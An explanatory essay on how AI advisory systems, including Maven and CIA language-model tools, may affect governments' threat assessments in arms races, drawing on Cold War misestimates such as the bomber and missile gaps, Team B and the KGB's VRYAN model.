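# AI advice to governments and the misjudging of threats in arms races

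## Threat assessment, arms races and the AI systems now used for advice

In an arms race, rival states build up their forces in response to one another. Each government has to estimate what forces its rivals have and what they intend to do with them, and those estimates help determine how much it spends on weapons and where it puts them. Governments now give part of this work to artificial intelligence (AI). American intelligence agencies use AI systems to sort intercepted messages and satellite images, to summarise foreign news and, in a few reported cases, to write intelligence reports. Armed forces in several countries use AI systems to propose targets. An *advisory AI system* is one that supplies assessments, forecasts or recommendations to officials, who make the decision themselves.

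Long before computers, states misjudged their rivals, both by arming against attacks that nobody was planning and by failing to detect real plans to attack. An AI adviser might reduce such mistakes, because it can read more evidence than any staff of analysts, but it might also repeat them faster and more persuasively. Its effect depends largely on what sort of judgement officials ask it for.

### Capability and intention

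A *threat assessment* is a judgement of what a rival can do and what it intends to do. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer defined perceived threat as estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent. The formula is of little use for calculation because nobody can measure intent, but multiplication fits because a rival thought to have almost no hostile intent is seen as almost no threat, however capable it is. British nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, for example, but American planners do not arm against them because they put Britain's intent to attack at roughly zero.

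Military capability leaves physical traces. Submarines need dockyards and missiles need test ranges, and satellites can photograph both. Analysts still get the number of weapons wrong, since a rival can hide some launchers and set up dummy ones, but there is a true number, and better pictures usually bring the estimate closer to it.

A rival's intentions are harder to judge than its capabilities. Only a few people know them, and those people have good reason to hide them and sometimes to lie about them. A government may not have formed an intention yet, since it can build a fleet before deciding what the fleet is for. Intentions can also change with an election or a crisis. They depend partly on what the other side does, so a state judging whether its rival will attack has to consider how the rival would respond to its own next move. Most of what a government does in public is consistent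 with more than one intention.

Intelligence services collect information about weapons and deliberations in different ways. Martin's *AI and expertise*, which the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published under a pen name in 2026, describes intelligence as a delegation. Decision-makers delegate their senses and their "sense-making" to a service because they cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles in person. The service can photograph the missiles by satellite, but to learn about the deliberations it has to recruit somebody with access to them and judge whether that person is well placed and honest. An advisory AI system adds a second delegation, in which analysts pass on some of the sense-making that officials had passed to them.

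A *misperception* is a false belief about a rival's capabilities or intentions, whether it overstates or understates the threat. The two errors cause opposite kinds of damage.

### The security dilemma and Jervis's two models

Suppose two states face each other across a strait, and State B puts a hundred new missile launchers on its coast. State A's analysts count them correctly. The launchers could sink an invasion fleet, and they could equally well destroy A's ports. B's leaders may have bought them because they fear A, but A's ports are in range whatever their motive.

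In a *security dilemma*, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950, the steps a state takes to defend itself make a rival less secure. This can happen even when nobody is stupid or malicious. Robert Jervis, who developed the idea, argued in a 1978 article that the dilemma is milder where defence is cheaper than attack and where defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, since fortifications, for example, alarm a neighbour less than missiles do.

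*Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (Jervis, 1976) sets out two models that give opposite advice on what A should do about the launchers. In the spiral model, B is afraid. If A responds with more missiles of its own, B takes them as proof that it was right to worry and buys another hundred. Jervis emphasized the psychology of A's leaders, who know that their own missiles are defensive and assume that B knows it too. So when B reacts, they conclude that B must be hostile. The result is a *spiral*, in which each side arms in response to the other, though neither wants a conflict.

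In the deterrence model, B is an aggressor that wants some of A's islands and is watching for signs of weakness. If A offers to freeze its deployments as a goodwill gesture, B learns that pressure works and applies more of it. The offer makes war more likely, whereas firmness would have kept the peace.

| | A stands firm | A makes concessions |
|---|---|---|
| B is afraid | B arms further, and a spiral begins | Tension eases |
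| B is aggressive | B holds back | B demands more |

The deterrence model and the spiral model each describe some rivals correctly. Jervis observed that people who disagree over whether to be tough or conciliatory tend to argue as if they held rival theories of how states behave, when they usually disagree about the intentions of a particular adversary. Either policy backfires if it is based on a wrong judgment of those intentions.

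Let *p* be the probability that B is aggressive, *R* the harm from standing firm against a frightened state, and *L* the harm from conceding to an aggressive one, and assume that the two correct choices do no harm. Firmness then has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*R* and concession an expected harm of *pL*, so firmness is the better policy whenever *p* is greater than *R*/(*R* + *L*). If conceding to an aggressor would be four times as harmful as provoking a frightened state, the threshold is one in five. An adviser who reports 25 per cent when the evidence supports 15 therefore reverses the policy, while the much larger error of reporting 90 per cent when the evidence supports 60 leaves it unchanged. Governments don't actually decide this way, since they mix firmness with reassurance and can only guess at *R* and *L*. But a modest bias in an estimate of intention can matter a great deal if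 the estimate is near the threshold.

### The chain from evidence to response

When A uses an AI adviser, its decision about the strait involves five steps. First, A collects evidence: photographs of the launchers, intercepted calls, and B's speeches and newspapers. Second, the model produces an assessment from this evidence. Third, an official reads the assessment alongside other information and decides whether to believe it. Fourth, the government decides to buy missiles or propose talks. Fifth, B responds, and its response becomes new evidence for A's model. A mistaken view of the threat can arise at any step, and because B's response feeds back into the evidence, that view can then appear to be confirmed.

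The AI used for advice is increasingly a *language model*, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train it on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. It writes by producing one likely fragment after another. Older military AI mostly recognised objects in images. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that language models learn from web pages, books and computer code across every subject. This is why the same model can translate an intercept, summarise a thousand reports and suggest a course of action. It can write fluently even when its answer is wrong. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that machine-written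 assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. This is a form of *automation bias*, the habit of following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants.

In principle, advisory AI leaves decisions to humans. It is one kind of *decision-support system*, the military term for software that presents information or options to a human decision-maker. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adopts a definition on which a human expert can accept or reject what the system suggests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines the AI versions more broadly, as software that can "ingest, generate, share, and act upon information", which includes acting as well as advising. The Pentagon may also be moving beyond advice. Its revised principles envision AI initiating action while humans monitor it, according to Insurance Journal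 (2026), drawing on Bloomberg News, whereas in current practice a human takes the first step.

The distinction between advising and deciding should hold up better in an arms race than on a battlefield. Budgets and deployments take months, legislatures vote on them, and several nuclear powers have said that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons. An AI system is therefore likely to influence an arms race mainly through its advice.

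### What is known about sorting and targeting

The best-documented system is the American military's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video that nobody had time to watch. The software company Palantir now builds the system, which combines satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. CSIS reports that the American command for the Middle East was feeding it from 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box. A user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result.

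In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had needed more than 2,000. The war against Iran began on February 28, 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. According to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026), classified use of Maven rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next, and at one point users were using about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads or writes) a day. A Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that Maven can also search libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action.

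These are measures of speed and volume, and there is little public information about how accurate the system was. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war when Al-Monitor (2026) covered it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that AI tools turned hours of work into seconds and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but DefenseScoop noted that he did not identify the tools.

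In one publicly known error, an American missile strike on the first day of the war destroyed a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that American intelligence maps still showed the site as part of a military base, years after it had been converted to civilian use. Klare considers AI's part in the strike unclear, and officials told The New York Times that human error was the likelier cause. The failure seems to have begun with the outdated map, and a model working from it would have classed the building as military however well it reasoned.

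Israel and Ukraine also use such systems in combat. Kahn and colleagues write that Israel's Gospel and Lavender generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants in Gaza. They add that early reports of operators having only seconds to approve a Lavender target were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva pool data from battlefield sensors and use it to make recommendations.

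Away from the battlefield, American intelligence agencies describe their use of AI mostly as sorting. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, has software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so analysts can pick the relevant fraction out of millions of intercepts, according to The Cipher Brief. In September 2026 the NSA's cybersecurity chief said that AI would do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The deputy head of the agency that runs America's spy satellites said it was looking for "more needles in bigger haystacks" without enough people to go through them (GovCIO Media, *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*).

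All of this concerns capability, such as how many launchers are on the coast and whether they moved last night. An analyst who doubts the answer can usually check the image.

### What is known about strategic assessment

Much less is public about whether AI systems help governments judge what a rival intends. The CIA, which has said the most, was running Osiris in 2024, a language-model tool that wrote annotated summaries of publicly and commercially available material and answered analysts' questions about it. Fortune (2024) reported that Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, would not say whether it was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks.

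The nearest thing to a machine for judging intentions is a CIA chatbot, revealed in January 2025, that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of presidents and prime ministers. CIA analysts have long compiled profiles of foreign leaders to predict their behaviour. The agency built the chatbot over two years, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. Mulchandani praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had put it into service. The article gives no figures on how often the virtual leaders respond as the real ones would. The chatbot can only recombine the information it was given, so it may help an analyst think through a profile without making the profile more accurate.

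In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He promised AI "coworkers" that would help analysts draft key judgments, edit their prose and check drafts against the agency's professional standards (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Ellis insisted that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with using it to help draft key judgments, because an analyst who edits an AI draft starts from the conclusion already in it. Key judgments are the conclusions at the front of an intelligence assessment, and often the only part a busy official reads. In an assessment of a rival's plans, they include the judgment about what the rival intends.

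Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further than Ellis's reported words by describing a document with no human involvement, possibly the first of its kind. If so, it was a first only for a certain kind of written report, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, was already circulating machine-made products in 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said these products carried a notice that they had "not been touched by human hands" because commanders, the defence secretary and the president should know. Neither agency has published the products, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them predicted what a foreign government would do.

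US intelligence officials say that people still make the judgments. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told a technology audience in June 2026 that "only people can decide which path to follow", and also called for aggressive adoption of AI and "smart risks", according to the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that his agency wanted access to every AI model on the market and that humans would "double-, triple-check" what the models produced. He was referring to compliance with surveillance law, which is a narrower check than whether an assessment is right. He did not say which models the agency uses, Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported. A presidential directive in June had told intelligence and defence agencies to give their staff the most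 advanced models without delay.

Language models in Maven also help analysts interpret what an adversary intends and develop possible courses of action, according to Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for the programme at the geospatial agency. In a targeting system, this presumably means interpreting what a missile crew or the troops in a column of vehicles intend to do over the next few hours. Judging whether a government means to fight a war in five years' time is a different problem, and success at the short-term task is weak evidence of success at it.

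Some insiders say the technology has fallen short on this kind of work. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser to the US Army's intelligence staff, said in November 2026 that automatic target recognition had "really earned its place", taking a huge burden off analysts. But he said vendors had repeatedly promised automated analysis and "that doesn't exist today", because analysis is partly an art. Mitchell (2026) reports the remarks in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*. They don't contradict the CIA's announcement, because a model can write an intelligence report without being able to replace the analyst. Damchik also acknowledged that AI helps with research and with querying data.

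Other obstacles include access to data and the time needed to review AI output. Much of the data that military decision-support tools need is in PowerPoint slides and unit-specific spreadsheets. In two case studies, on ammunition supply and air sortie planning, CSET found that getting access to the data was a bigger hurdle than writing the software. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, analysts may get a machine-generated correlation in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate on it and for someone to validate the sources. The CIA, according to the same piece, was still working out how to cite AI-assisted analysis and how much confidence to attach to it.

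The use of AI in targeting and sorting is documented, with figures, while its use in strategic assessment is known mostly from speeches. This lack of documentation is weak evidence about whether AI works for strategic assessment, because agencies would keep a successful system for reading a rival's intentions secret and would probably be just as quiet about an unsuccessful one.

### China and the United Kingdom

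Evidence about China comes largely from purchasing documents. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, of CSET, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They found that it was seeking AI for every domain of warfare, including decision-support systems and tools to combine data from many sensors. The PLA is likely using language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for intelligence work, according to Recorded Future (2025), an American threat-intelligence firm. The firm also found a patent application from a state-owned defence institute, dated December 2024, for a military language model trained on sources ranging from spies' reports to satellite imagery and meant to support every phase of intelligence work. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* also summarises articles in the PLA's official newspaper that discuss using such models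 to write intelligence products and support commanders' decisions.

Requests for proposals and patent applications show what an army would like to buy or an institute would like to own, not that a working system exists. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, reads the procurement documents as real adoption of DeepSeek, but it also reports a continuing debate inside China, where some powerful institutions are sceptical of its usefulness. These are also American readings of Chinese capability and intention, so they are themselves threat assessments, with the usual difficulty of judging intention.

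There is very little information about the United Kingdom. Semafor says that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, was using AI by 2024, but doesn't say for what. NATO allies use Maven, and members may also bring their own tools. The alliance acts by consensus, and its 32 member states have 85 intelligence and security services among them. In AFCEA's *AI, Data-Sharing and Avoiding the Next ‘Failure of Imagination’*, NATO's former intelligence chief, David Cattler, asked how allies would reconcile their conclusions if each one's model led it to a different conclusion from much the same data.

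In April 2026 the PLA's newspaper responded to the Iran war by urging China's military to adopt AI faster, Liu (2026) reported. Its commentary called the American and Israeli campaign a turning point for AI-driven warfare, the first in which AI had been used throughout the cycle from intelligence analysis to damage assessment. The Pentagon had been telling Congress about China's investment in AI for intelligence analysis and "decision-making assistance", DefenseScoop noted.

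## How governments misjudged their rivals in earlier arms races

American estimates of Soviet forces during the Cold War provide an unusually full record of how a government misjudges a rival. The CIA has declassified many of them, and Soviet papers that reached Western archives after the war ended supply many of the true figures. The most important were the National Intelligence Estimates, joint forecasts for the president in which the American intelligence agencies recorded their disagreements in footnotes.

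### The bomber gap

On July 13, 1955, American air attachés at an air display in Moscow counted 28 Bisons, new Soviet jet bombers that looked capable of reaching the United States. The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose account Bird and Bird reprint in the CIA collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, writes that Air Force intelligence assumed the Soviet Union had built about twice that number. The attachés may have counted some aircraft twice. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, ten Bisons apparently circled the stands and were taken for at least 20, leading analysts to infer a fleet of up to 40. Kaplan calls the circling an unconfirmed theory.

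To forecast production, analysts estimated the floor space of the Bison factory from German wartime photographs. They assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that output would rise with experience as it did in American aircraft plants, and that a second factory would follow. These assumptions gave a forecast of roughly 500 bombers by the early 1960s. The figure seemed right because American targeting studies had found that the Soviet Union would need about 500 to hit all the targets analysts believed it wanted to hit. In an estimate of March 1956, analysts admitted that they were relying partly on "judgments of how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements". Another estimate that year forecast about 800 heavy bombers in service by mid-1960, including both Bisons and propeller-driven Bears.

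The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bison bombers and kept about 100 Bears in service. The campaign to build American bombers faster gained strength after the air display (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), and the United States eventually built almost 750 B-52s.

CIA economists, who had long experience of reading serial numbers on Soviet goods, found the mistake by studying the numbers on the Bisons' tails. They saw endings of 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The Air Force replied, with some reason, that a few photographs could not outweigh the air display and the size of the plant. But about a year after the forecast of 800, the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* put only 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears in operational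 units, where about 90 and 130 had been forecast. A White House paper, *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, records that within a year the agencies cut their forecast for 1959 from 250–450 heavy bombers to 100–150.

The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* reports that U-2 photographs from the summer of 1956 disproved an Air Force claim that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bison bombers. The official forecasts also fell over the following year. According to a popular story, however, the photographs led to an overestimate through a sampling error. In July a U-2 photographed 30 Bisons at an airfield near Leningrad, and analysts supposedly multiplied that number by the number of Soviet bomber bases, not realizing that the 30 were the entire fleet. If anyone did the multiplication, it doesn't seem to have raised the total.

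### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. The following month US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States expected to have 65 Atlas missiles by 1961. Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence had kept the number 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". This allowed analysts to drop the bomber forecast but keep the belief about Soviet aims that had produced it.

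President Eisenhower received the Gaither report in the same month. He had asked a panel under H. Rowan Gaither to study fallout shelters. The panel, relying on Air Force intelligence, recommended raising military spending by half. Eisenhower kept the report secret and largely ignored it, but its conclusions leaked.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the alarm. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA accepted this as fact in papers that year. Yet American radar in Turkey had detected only six ICBM tests by the summer of 1958. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the Atlas, saw that six tests could not lead to 500 missiles, because his own company needed at least 20 tests to make a missile ready for service. He concluded that the CIA must be missing tests. CIA officials noticed the same contradiction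 but slowly concluded that the forecast was wrong.

By February 1960 the agencies had settled on lower estimates of Soviet launchers, but these were still far too high. A CIA history in Bird and Bird's collection compares them with the number the Soviet Union actually had.

| | Actual launchers | Majority forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
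| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, every US intelligence agency thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to have more than 200 ICBM launchers in mid-1961. Their agreement was weak evidence that they were right, because they all assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy its first ICBM widely. That missile needed enormous support facilities and a fuel that could not stay in the tank for long, and Soviet leaders were waiting for a better one. This was a *correlated error*, a mistake that several advisers make together because they share data, methods or assumptions. By August 1960 the agencies disagreed about mid-1963. The Army and Navy forecast 200 missiles, the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700, all more than double the actual number.

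Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tried to guard against such errors. They reran their studies of a Soviet surprise attack with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, and thought this allowed generously for overestimation. But RAND received its estimates only from the Air Force and did not know that some agencies were forecasting 50.

Two new sources corrected the US estimate of Soviet missile strength. The CORONA satellites returned their first usable film in August 1960, and one mission produced usable photographs of more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights had. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

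### Wohlstetter's opposite charge

*Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) found that American defence secretaries usually underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would have, although many American critics of the arms race had concluded from the missile gap that Washington always overestimated. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had himself warned at RAND of a Soviet surprise attack, collected 51 predictions that the secretaries had made between 1962 and 1971, most of them as ranges. The middle of the range was too high only twice, and even the top reached the actual number only nine times. For ICBMs, the middle averaged 67 per cent of the actual total. Because that total included launchers the Americans already knew about, he also compared growth alone, and found that predicted growth was only a third of actual growth.

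Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had led officials to underestimate Soviet forces. They also tended to assume that Soviet leaders shared an American theory that a couple of hundred missiles are enough to deter an attack. In 1965 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said he saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match the American force, but it later overtook the United States in missile numbers. Wohlstetter pointed out that even during the missile gap, the Americans had underestimated the number of shorter-range Soviet missiles aimed at Europe by roughly as much as they overestimated the number of ICBMs aimed at the United States.

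His 51 predictions all concern one Soviet build-up, so they are not independent tests. A single mistaken belief, that the build-up would stop early, could make most of them too low. The series also begins just after the missile gap ended. But it refutes the claim that American governments always overestimate their rivals, and it means that an adviser who corrected for past alarmism would have done worse in the 1960s.

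### Team B

Members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, who thought the estimates too mild, were receptive to Wohlstetter's charge. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outside experts reexamine the agencies' secret data. Three panels studied Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and objectives. The name Team B usually refers to the panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

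Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) described the panel's task as determining "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the intelligence agencies believed. A clever advocate can make a good case for most claims about intentions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) found that the choice of panel members had predetermined the outcome. It also faulted the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to argue against famous and articulate opponents.

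Team B inferred from the scale of the Soviet build-up that Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. One test of that view was whether Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos, which depends heavily on accuracy. Engineers measure accuracy by the *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius within which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo from any distance up to *r*, its chance of success is 1 − (½)^*k*, where *k* = (*r*/CEP)². With an illustrative *r* of 300 metres and two warheads aimed at each of America's 1,000 silos, about 140 silos survive if the CEP is 250 metres and about 460 if it is 400 metres.

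In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) compared American intelligence estimates with the papers of a Soviet official and found that the Americans had overestimated both the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet silos. Before Team B, the agencies put the circular error probable (CEP) of the newest Soviet missiles, the radius within which half the warheads are expected to land, at 470 metres. Afterwards they generally assumed about 400 metres, which was even less accurate, since the true figure was 650 to 700. For the next generation of missiles, the agencies estimated 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners estimated 350 to 400. American analysts also believed Soviet silos could withstand at least 5,000 pounds of pressure per square inch, when the strongest could withstand 1,500. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union's ability to destroy American silos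 in 1991 barely matched what American intelligence had reported ten years earlier.

The Senate committee had praised the technical panels for their constructive exchanges with the agencies but declined to judge whose estimates were right. Those exchanges evidently did not prevent a less accurate estimate. Team B's forecast for Backfire bombers was wrong mainly about pace. Team B expected about 500 by early 1984, when the Soviet Union had 235, though The Space Review reports that the Soviet Union eventually built almost 500.

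Fear of a "window of vulnerability", in which a Soviet strike could destroy America's land-based missiles, helped win support for the MX missile, the Trident II submarine missile and eventually the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defence programme. A presidential commission rejected the idea of such a window in 1983, judging a disarming Soviet attack virtually impossible. Podvig's figures, however, did not appear until 25 years later.

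Pipes never accepted that Team B had been wrong about Soviet intentions. In *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* he traced the American view of nuclear weapons to scientists who thought the weapons were useful only for deterrence, and he accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet generals agreed. Podvig's documents are evidence against Pipes's view. They show that Soviet planners put most of their effort into missiles that could survive an attack and be fired afterwards, and that they dropped a guided warhead that a first strike would have needed. The political scientist Richard Betts has suggested that the two sides of the debate were partly answering different questions. Soviet doctrine called for seizing the advantage if war came, but Soviet leaders very much wanted to avoid war.

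### Whether the estimates drove the spending

Historians disagree over whether false estimates caused American military spending or gave cover to people who wanted it anyway. Podvig describes the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s as largely a reaction to the Soviet programme, and thinks the supposed vulnerability of American silos significantly influenced the decision to seek new missiles. In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson said, when speaking of satellite photographs, that "we were building things we didn't need to build".

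Kaplan puts more weight on the interests of the military services. A large Soviet bomber force justified more money for the American one, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for funds, consistently gave lower estimates of Soviet missile numbers. Some of the chronology supports him. A presidential commission was asking for more bombers in 1948, years before anyone had seen the Soviet Bison bomber, and the United States filled 1,000 missile silos after the missile gap had vanished.

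Wohlstetter doubted that overestimating a threat raises budgets. A large enough threat can make a response look futile, which was McNamara's main argument against a big missile-defence system. Wohlstetter also noted that American spending on strategic forces was high from 1956 to 1961 and then declined. But those were the years of the feared bomber and missile gaps, so his figures fit the view that fear raised spending about as well as they fit his own.

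The American armed services probably already wanted the weapons, and the estimates of Soviet strength helped them persuade people who did not. The estimates were not enough on their own. Eisenhower had his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, find out what had become of the bomber gap, and after learning how many assumptions had gone into it, Eisenhower felt able to resist the panic over missiles. Podvig finds that the Soviet build-up owed more to the inertia of the arms industry than to anything the Americans did, which does not fit easily with a simple spiral in which each side arms in response to the other.

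### The causes, and what an AI adviser would change

Nobody can rerun these cases with an AI adviser, but the records show what it would have had to work with.

AI could have helped most with *unrepresentative samples*. The tail numbers were visible in photographs that the government already had, and software that compared every picture might have found the pattern in hours. AI offers more analysis, but it could not have supplied the missing evidence from places that no camera had reached. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on Soviet missiles, reported in February 1960 that doubling or tripling the number of analysts would probably not speed up progress much over the next year or two.

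AI advice would probably not expose a *rival's bluff*. Khrushchev's boasts appeared in speeches, then in newspapers and American political debate, and a system that reads all of these could easily mistake one repeated claim for many. It might also compare the boasts with the six tests, but Lanphier did that and still drew the wrong conclusion. Deciding which evidence to distrust requires already having a view of the rival.

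The Americans expected too many Soviet bombers in the 1950s and too few missiles in the 1960s because they assumed that Soviet leaders thought as they did. The foreword to the 1956 estimate stated that the estimate relied on guesses about what Soviet leaders would want. An AI adviser trained on decades of American strategic writing may make the same guess without anyone having written it down, which could hide the error. Asking the model to argue from several accounts of Soviet thinking would help, but the official using it would have to know to ask.

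An AI system has no budget to protect, but *agencies with budgets at stake* can still skew its advice because they choose the documents it reads and the question it answers. RAND's analysts were independent and careful, yet the Air Force's figures misled them. A model given Team B's instructions would very likely have produced a good case for ambitious Soviet aims, and officials might have found that case harder to discount than one from a panel of known hawks.

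*Worst-case reasoning* depends on what officials ask for. The March 1956 estimate described "gross capabilities", meaning the probable maximum, and stated that analysts could not be confident the Soviet Union would reach them. If an AI summary left out that definition, the maximum would read as a forecast. Officials could reduce this danger by asking for the most likely number as well as the highest. Worst-case reasoning is harder to correct when officials treat failure to find a weapon as proof that the enemy has hidden it. George Keegan, an intelligence officer at Strategic Air Command, had trained in a group whose job was to imagine horrifying things the Russians might be doing and then look for the evidence. By the late 1950s he was giving briefings on Soviet missiles concealed in barns and medieval monasteries. A language model could generate as many such scenarios as an officer requested,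 in seconds.

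## The Soviet computer model that scored the balance of power

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began using a computer program to watch for conditions in which the United States might be tempted to attack. The program reduced the balance of power between the two countries to a single number. The KGB reportedly sent the results once a month to the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the Soviet Union.

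Most public knowledge of the program comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed American and British officials. The US government released the report in 2015, but censors blacked out the sources for its description of the computer model. The KGB's archives have never been generally open to scholars, so outsiders cannot compare that description with the program itself.

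### How the scoring worked

The program was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The KGB developed it in the mid-1970s to follow what Soviet officials called the *correlation of forces*, meaning the balance of military, economic and political strength between the two sides. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo that Western technology was advancing so fast, and relations with America had become so complicated, that it could no longer assess the balance without a computer model.

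KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. Under that assumption, a measure of relative strength could also serve as a warning of war.

The database held about 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly drawn from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, with help from prominent economists and military experts. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

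The model's builders fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

Some KGB officers had expected the score to rise as Soviet technology improved, but it fell. If it had dropped below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The released text also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would have attacked first within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors removed the words showing who made the claim. The board had no evidence that the Politburo ever drew up contingency plans based on the scores, and it thought the model had no link to military operational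 plans.

### Where human judgement came in

The score of 45 depended heavily on the weights. Nobody has published VRYAN's formula, but a much simpler model with invented figures illustrates the effect. In it, Soviet military strength is 60 per cent of America's and Soviet economic strength is 30 per cent. If the two count equally, the score is 45. If military strength counts twice as much as economic strength, the score is 50. If economic strength counts twice as much, the score is 40 and the Soviet Union has reached the critical threshold, although the facts about both countries are the same. The choice of elements also affects the score, since a list with hundreds of entries on industry and a dozen on submarines favours the country with more industry.

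The thresholds were even harder to justify. No nuclear power had ever launched a surprise attack on another, so the KGB had no past cases to show whether the danger began at 40, at 20 or at no threshold at all. The history that did exist counted against the premise, because the United States had not attacked in 1961, when it discovered how few intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had.

The factors from the Second World War, such as labour and raw materials, were also better suited to a long war. A surprise nuclear attack might be over in an hour, and deterring one depends on how many weapons the victim could still fire afterwards. The board reported American computer simulations, which it described as approximating VRYAN, in which the surviving Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads needed for Soviet war aims, though that is still about 1,500. Marshal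 Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in September 1983 that the side under attack would always have enough weapons left to do "unacceptable damage" and that only suicides would gamble on striking first.

VRYAN may well have measured capability correctly. The Soviet Union was falling behind in technology and wealth, and the model's score showed this to leaders who would have preferred the opposite result. The mistake was to treat Soviet weakness as evidence of American intentions. More data on Soviet currency reserves could have made the score more accurate, but it would not have made that premise more likely to be true.

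Some Americans also worried about numerical analysis of defence questions. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, warned that quantitative methods had inherent limits in defence decisions and said that human judgement was essential. The Pentagon replied that its arrangements for such analysis were satisfactory.

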